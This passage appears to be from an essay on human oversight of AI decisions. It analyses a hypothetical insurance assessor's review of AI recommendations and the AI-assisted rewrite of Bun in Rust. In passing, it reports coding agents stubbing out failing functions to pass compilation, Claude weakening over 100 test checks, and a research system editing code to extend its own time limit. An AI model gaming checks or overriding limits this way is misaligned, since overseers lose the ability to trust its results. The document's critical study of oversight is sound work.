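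Two other differences weaken the comparison with the assessor. A director may spend a year or more on one film, and we would doubt that someone who released 200 a day was their author. Also, when a director leaves the lighting to a cinematographer, the cinematographer understands those choices and can explain them. If the assessor leaves the reasons for a refusal to the system, there may be no person who can explain them. The supplier's engineers could explain how the system works in general, but they have never seen the claim.

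The comparison does support her when she works like a good director. Suppose she takes the week's 15 late claims with no hardship box ticked and spends ten minutes on each. She reads the evidence, tells the system which facts matter, sends back drafts that misuse them and signs only what she can defend. The system may have written every sentence, but she has understood and endorsed each letter and can answer for it. But she signed the theft letter after four seconds, and she would have to read it before she could answer the customer's first question.

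## Combining the tests into a judgement and repairing what fails

In one week, the assessor wrote a burst-pipe letter that she can defend and signed a theft letter that she hadn't read. If a manager asks whether she controls "the work", the answer differs by file. The test results are therefore more useful side by side than combined into a single grade.

### Why a total score misleads

Suppose the insurer averaged two of its results, the catch rate on planted errors and the human share of causal influence. Carla read every file in a week when the system made no mistakes. She caught 80% of the planted errors and had an influence of 0, so her average would be 40%. An assessor who decided every file by tossing a coin would catch about half the planted errors and have an influence of 1, for an average of about 75%, even though they would get about 500 of the 1,000 decisions wrong.

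A high score for authorship can inflate a total in the same way. Suppose the assessor has to refuse a claim because of the supplier's standard of evidence, and she writes a clear, considerate letter that she can explain line by line. Writing the letter raises her total, even though she had no say in the refusal.

Averaging also lets a good result on one test offset a bad result on any other. That is sometimes reasonable, since an operator whose written rules work well can read fewer files. But if the software pays a claim after she has refused it, no amount of understanding makes up for that.

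| Test | The assessor's result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Her changes take effect, but she has 2.25 minutes per file and caught 3 of 20 planted errors | She can stop an error but seldom notices one |
| Audit trail | The log for claim 0417 shows evidence and a reason. On 100 sampled files she disagreed with the system 12 times and gave way 9 times | She used her own judgement on some files and may have deferred on others |
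| Legal involvement | The burst-pipe decision would probably pass, and a refusal signed unread after four seconds would probably fail | Her involvement varies from file to file |
| Tracking | 6 of 10 hardship claims changed when she changed the rule | The system follows her reason if the customer ticked a box |
| Tracing | She predicted 15 of 20 results, and always answering "refuse" would have scored 13 | She knew little about how the system would behave |
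| Causal influence | Her share is 0.26, from 30 changes | She affects the results, for better or worse |
| Authorship | She refused 16 of 20 claims when the draft argued for refusal and 7 of 20 when it argued for payment | Her opinion often depends on the draft |

She has real control over the files she studies and partial control over the rule for late claims. She has little more than formal authority over most of the other files. She can't change her daily target or the standard of evidence.

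### Does her review help?

The assessor changes 30 recommendations a week. If she catches 15% of the 50 errors, 7.5 of her changes are corrections, and the other 22.5 turn sound recommendations into wrong decisions. With the 42.5 errors she misses, that makes 65 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if she had signed everything unread.

A quarter of her changes correct an error. Only 5% of all files contain one, so that is five times the rate she would get by changing files at random. But changing a correct recommendation introduces an error, so her review reduces errors overall only if more than half her changes are corrections.

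She breaks even when she corrects 15 errors and spoils 15 sound recommendations, which is a catch rate of 15/50, or 30%. For any number of changes and errors:

Break-even catch rate = changes / (2 × errors)

Twenty planted errors are too few to show which side of 30% she is on. If she caught 9 of 60, the catch rate would be the same, but the interval would exclude 30%:

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for her catch rate | Wrong decisions left each week |
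|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% | 77 to 42 |
| 9 of 60 | 7% to 27% | 73 to 53 |

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, that she makes 30 changes every week, and that each file has only two possible decisions, one of them right. It also assumes that the system makes 50 errors. If it made 100, the break-even rate would be 15%, and her review would neither help nor harm.

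The insurer can check whether her review helped, without knowing how many errors the system made, by having an expert re-examine the 30 files she changed. If fewer than 15 of the changes were corrections, her review did harm that week.

The total also counts every error equally, although a wrong refusal is usually worse for the customer than a wrong payment is for the insurer. Of her 30 changes, 24 turn an acceptance into a refusal. If she catches 15% of each kind of error, only 6 of those 24 are right, and the other 18 refuse valid claims. She also corrects 1.5 of the system's 10 wrong refusals, so the number of wrong refusals rises from 10 to 26.5 a week. A second assessor could spend ten minutes on each of the 24 before the letters go out, which would take four hours.

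### Jarred Sumner's port of Bun

The same profile applies to a real operator with far more amplification. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, and merged the result after 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which gives an amplification of about 100.

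The merged change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, he would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, so his control has to come from something other than reading every line.

**Specifications.** Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Sumner read over. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.

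Sumner also changed his instructions when the agents went wrong. When he told them to make the code compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments explaining why. He then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says the problem stopped within hours. This is some evidence of tracking, although he didn't rerun the same work under the old instructions for comparison.

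Bun's test suite makes over a million checks, and the new version passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged it. He says nobody deleted or skipped a test, and that he personally confirmed the tests were running. The suite was written in TypeScript, so the agents didn't have to translate it.

A similar project shows how much that last detail matters. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes translating the system that connects customers' software to Claude. Claude wrote the first version of the core code in about a week. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) that in April the new code passed about 98% of its tests but matched the old system's results on only about a quarter of real requests. While translating the tests, the AI had weakened more than 100 checks. Engineers then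 sent real requests to both versions and compared the results at each stage. They moved public traffic to the new system in September.

**Review.** Two AI reviewers checked every line of Bun's new code. They saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner says that he checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies, and that he read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the Zig with the Rust.

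His account doesn't show how much he read, which files he read, or what share of errors he and the AI reviewers each caught. By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which a person comparing the two versions by eye is likely to miss. Planting a few such errors would have shown whether the reviewers could find them.

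The account also describes no independent human check. Sumner gave the writing and the reviewing to separate agents because whoever writes code is biased toward getting it accepted. But he ran the project and merged the change himself, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. Liu (2026), a blogger, noted that two bots had approved the change while the only other human reviewer had not yet responded.

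In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust a test suite to check a million new lines of code when it had failed to catch the many bugs in the old code. The question is a good one, even though Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner. The tests can show that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, and Rust's compiler rules out some common memory errors. Neither catches other kinds of mistakes in cases the tests don't cover.

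On this evidence, Sumner had strong control over the aim and method of the port but much less over individual lines. To test whether he understands the result, someone could pick files at random and ask him to predict how they behave in unusual cases.

The evidence also covers only those 11 days. Piirainen, a frustrated user, reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that in one month that summer a bot made 15,800 changes to Bun's code and Sumner made 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". The new version came out as a stable release on 20 August (Bun, 2026), and a judgement about that release would need evidence from those later months.

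### Repairs and their costs

Giving the claims assessor more freedom to override would probably make her results worse, because three-quarters of her changes already do harm. She first needs to get better at recognising errors.

One repair is to give the assessor fewer files. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a filter for his coding agent. The filter approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. With a similar filter, the assessor would get 100 files a week and have 22.5 minutes for each.

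But nobody reads the other 900 files. If the filter chose files at random, her 100 would contain only 5 errors, so even a perfect review would leave 45. If it chose well and her files contained 30 errors, she could correct 24 and spoil 4 sound recommendations, which would leave 30 errors in total. The insurer should therefore also plant errors before the filter runs, to see how many reach her.

Reviewing plans may be a better use of an operator's attention than reviewing single commands. But Passi and Singh point out that agents often revise a plan while carrying it out. When Sakana AI tested a system that automates research, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Approving a plan is worth much more if software enforces the plan's limits.

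Plans also take effort to write. If the operator gives too little detail, the agent has to guess, and if she spells out everything, she has done much of the work herself. Three hours of preparation was not much time for Sumner's project. The same effort would make sense for the insurer's rule on late claims, which applies to many files, but not for a single burst-pipe claim.

**Making mistakes reversible.** In August 2026 Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to speed up its Claude app, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). People approved every change, but at that pace their approvals are weak evidence that they read the changes carefully. The engineers also put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, and tried the riskiest on employees first. They report no incident that affected customers.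 The insurer could similarly hold refusal letters for a day while someone checks a sample, though customers would wait longer.

**Independent information.** The engineers who compared the two versions of Anthropic's API could detect errors without relying on the agents' account. The assessor could do the same by phoning customers, but thirty 15-minute calls would take a full working day.

**Power to stop without penalty.** At 2.25 minutes a file, half an hour on one difficult claim puts the assessor 13 files behind. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name who can halt a process, order a rerun or contest a result, and treat this as part of that person's job. If she stops the queue, the insurer should reduce her target for the day. Some stops will be unnecessary and will make customers wait longer.

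**Reasons before approval.** Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an AI system gradually wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They suggest having reviewers record their own view first and, at important moments, asking them questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" If answering such questions took the assessor five minutes on each of 100 files, she would have just under two minutes for each of the others. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

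**Practice without AI.** They also recommend that people regularly do the task unaided, so that somebody still understands the work well enough to judge it. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to take over. If the assessor worked without the system one day a month, she would settle 10 claims that day instead of 200, and someone else would have to take the other 190. Over several months, those days would also show how accurate she is on her own.

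*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no trial of these measures in combination. It also suggests that when operators miss planted errors, employers give them a break, a different task or more training.

The supplier should be careful about training the system on the assessor's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed explanations, the system will learn to produce more of them, and errors will become even harder to notice.

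**Moving liability.** The manager answers for the target. The supplier should likewise answer for faults such as missed letters, and the assessor only for decisions she had the time and evidence to make. Passi and Singh advise organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt a system, because either may be hard to get after a failure. The supplier may charge more for accepting the risk, and an assessor with less liability might take less care.

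### If the system is better, why keep the operator's agency?

The break-even calculation supports this objection. The system makes 50 errors alone and probably about 65 with the assessor involved, so an insurer that cared only about the number of correct decisions would stop showing her the files.

The usual reason given for human oversight is safety. In a discussion recorded by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Johann Laux explains that a major reason for it is that AI systems make errors and people can reduce the resulting risks. But this justifies only oversight that works, and the assessor's oversight probably doesn't.

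Safety does give the insurer a good reason to keep someone with her skills. Suppose a change in policy wording makes the system wrong on 100 of the week's 1,000 files. If she examined 26 random files at the old pace of 45 minutes each, she would have a 94% chance of including at least one of the 100. She could then alert the office before the error continued for months. This supports having a skilled person check a sample carefully, but not having her sign all 1,000 files.

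Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated the advances in software that would make human oversight unnecessary. That is true in general, but Anthropic's automated check already catches far more dangerous commands than its typical tester did, so the safety argument may weaken for some tasks sooner than for others.

Some people who rely heavily on automation still keep control of certain work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. The engineer at Nuro reviews what his agent writes about other people's code before it goes out. A vendor selected these examples, so they may not be typical, but they show that people can give up most approvals and keep the ones they care about.

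Another reason is fairness to the operator, since it is unfair to blame the assessor for decisions she had no real chance to influence. The insurer can fix this either by giving her control or by no longer holding her responsible. Fairness therefore requires changing the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that she should stay involved in the decisions.

People may also value using their own judgement at work, even when a machine would do the job better. Losing that matters, but customers shouldn't have to accept more wrong refusals so that the assessor can have a more satisfying job. The argument for leaving decisions to the assessor is stronger when no answer is clearly correct. For example, how lenient to be with a widower who missed the deadline depends partly on what the office should value, and until somebody decides that, there is no standard by which the system could be better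 than the assessor.

Sumner's project shows that AI can also increase this kind of agency. He wanted to stop worrying about crashes, and he says his team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand. AI let him carry out that aim, though he gave up control over many individual lines.

The alternative is to automate openly. An article on DEV Community, a site for programmers, reports that IBM executives have called for human accountability instead of humans in the loop. The insurer would take the assessor's name off the routine letters and name a senior manager who is accountable for them. It would also give customers the notice and human review that UK law already requires for automated refusals.

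This would be more honest than the present arrangement and probably produce fewer errors. It works less well when a mistake can't be undone, such as a refusal of urgent treatment, or when the people affected are unlikely to appeal. A company can also announce that it accepts responsibility and then resist every claim for compensation, so customers need a practical way to enforce the promise.

A mixture seems best for this office. The assessor could spend 900 minutes a week on 20 appeals, 150 minutes on the 15 late claims with no hardship box ticked, and most of the remaining 1,200 on 26 files chosen at random. She would sign about 60 decisions a week instead of 1,000 and would have read the evidence for all of them.
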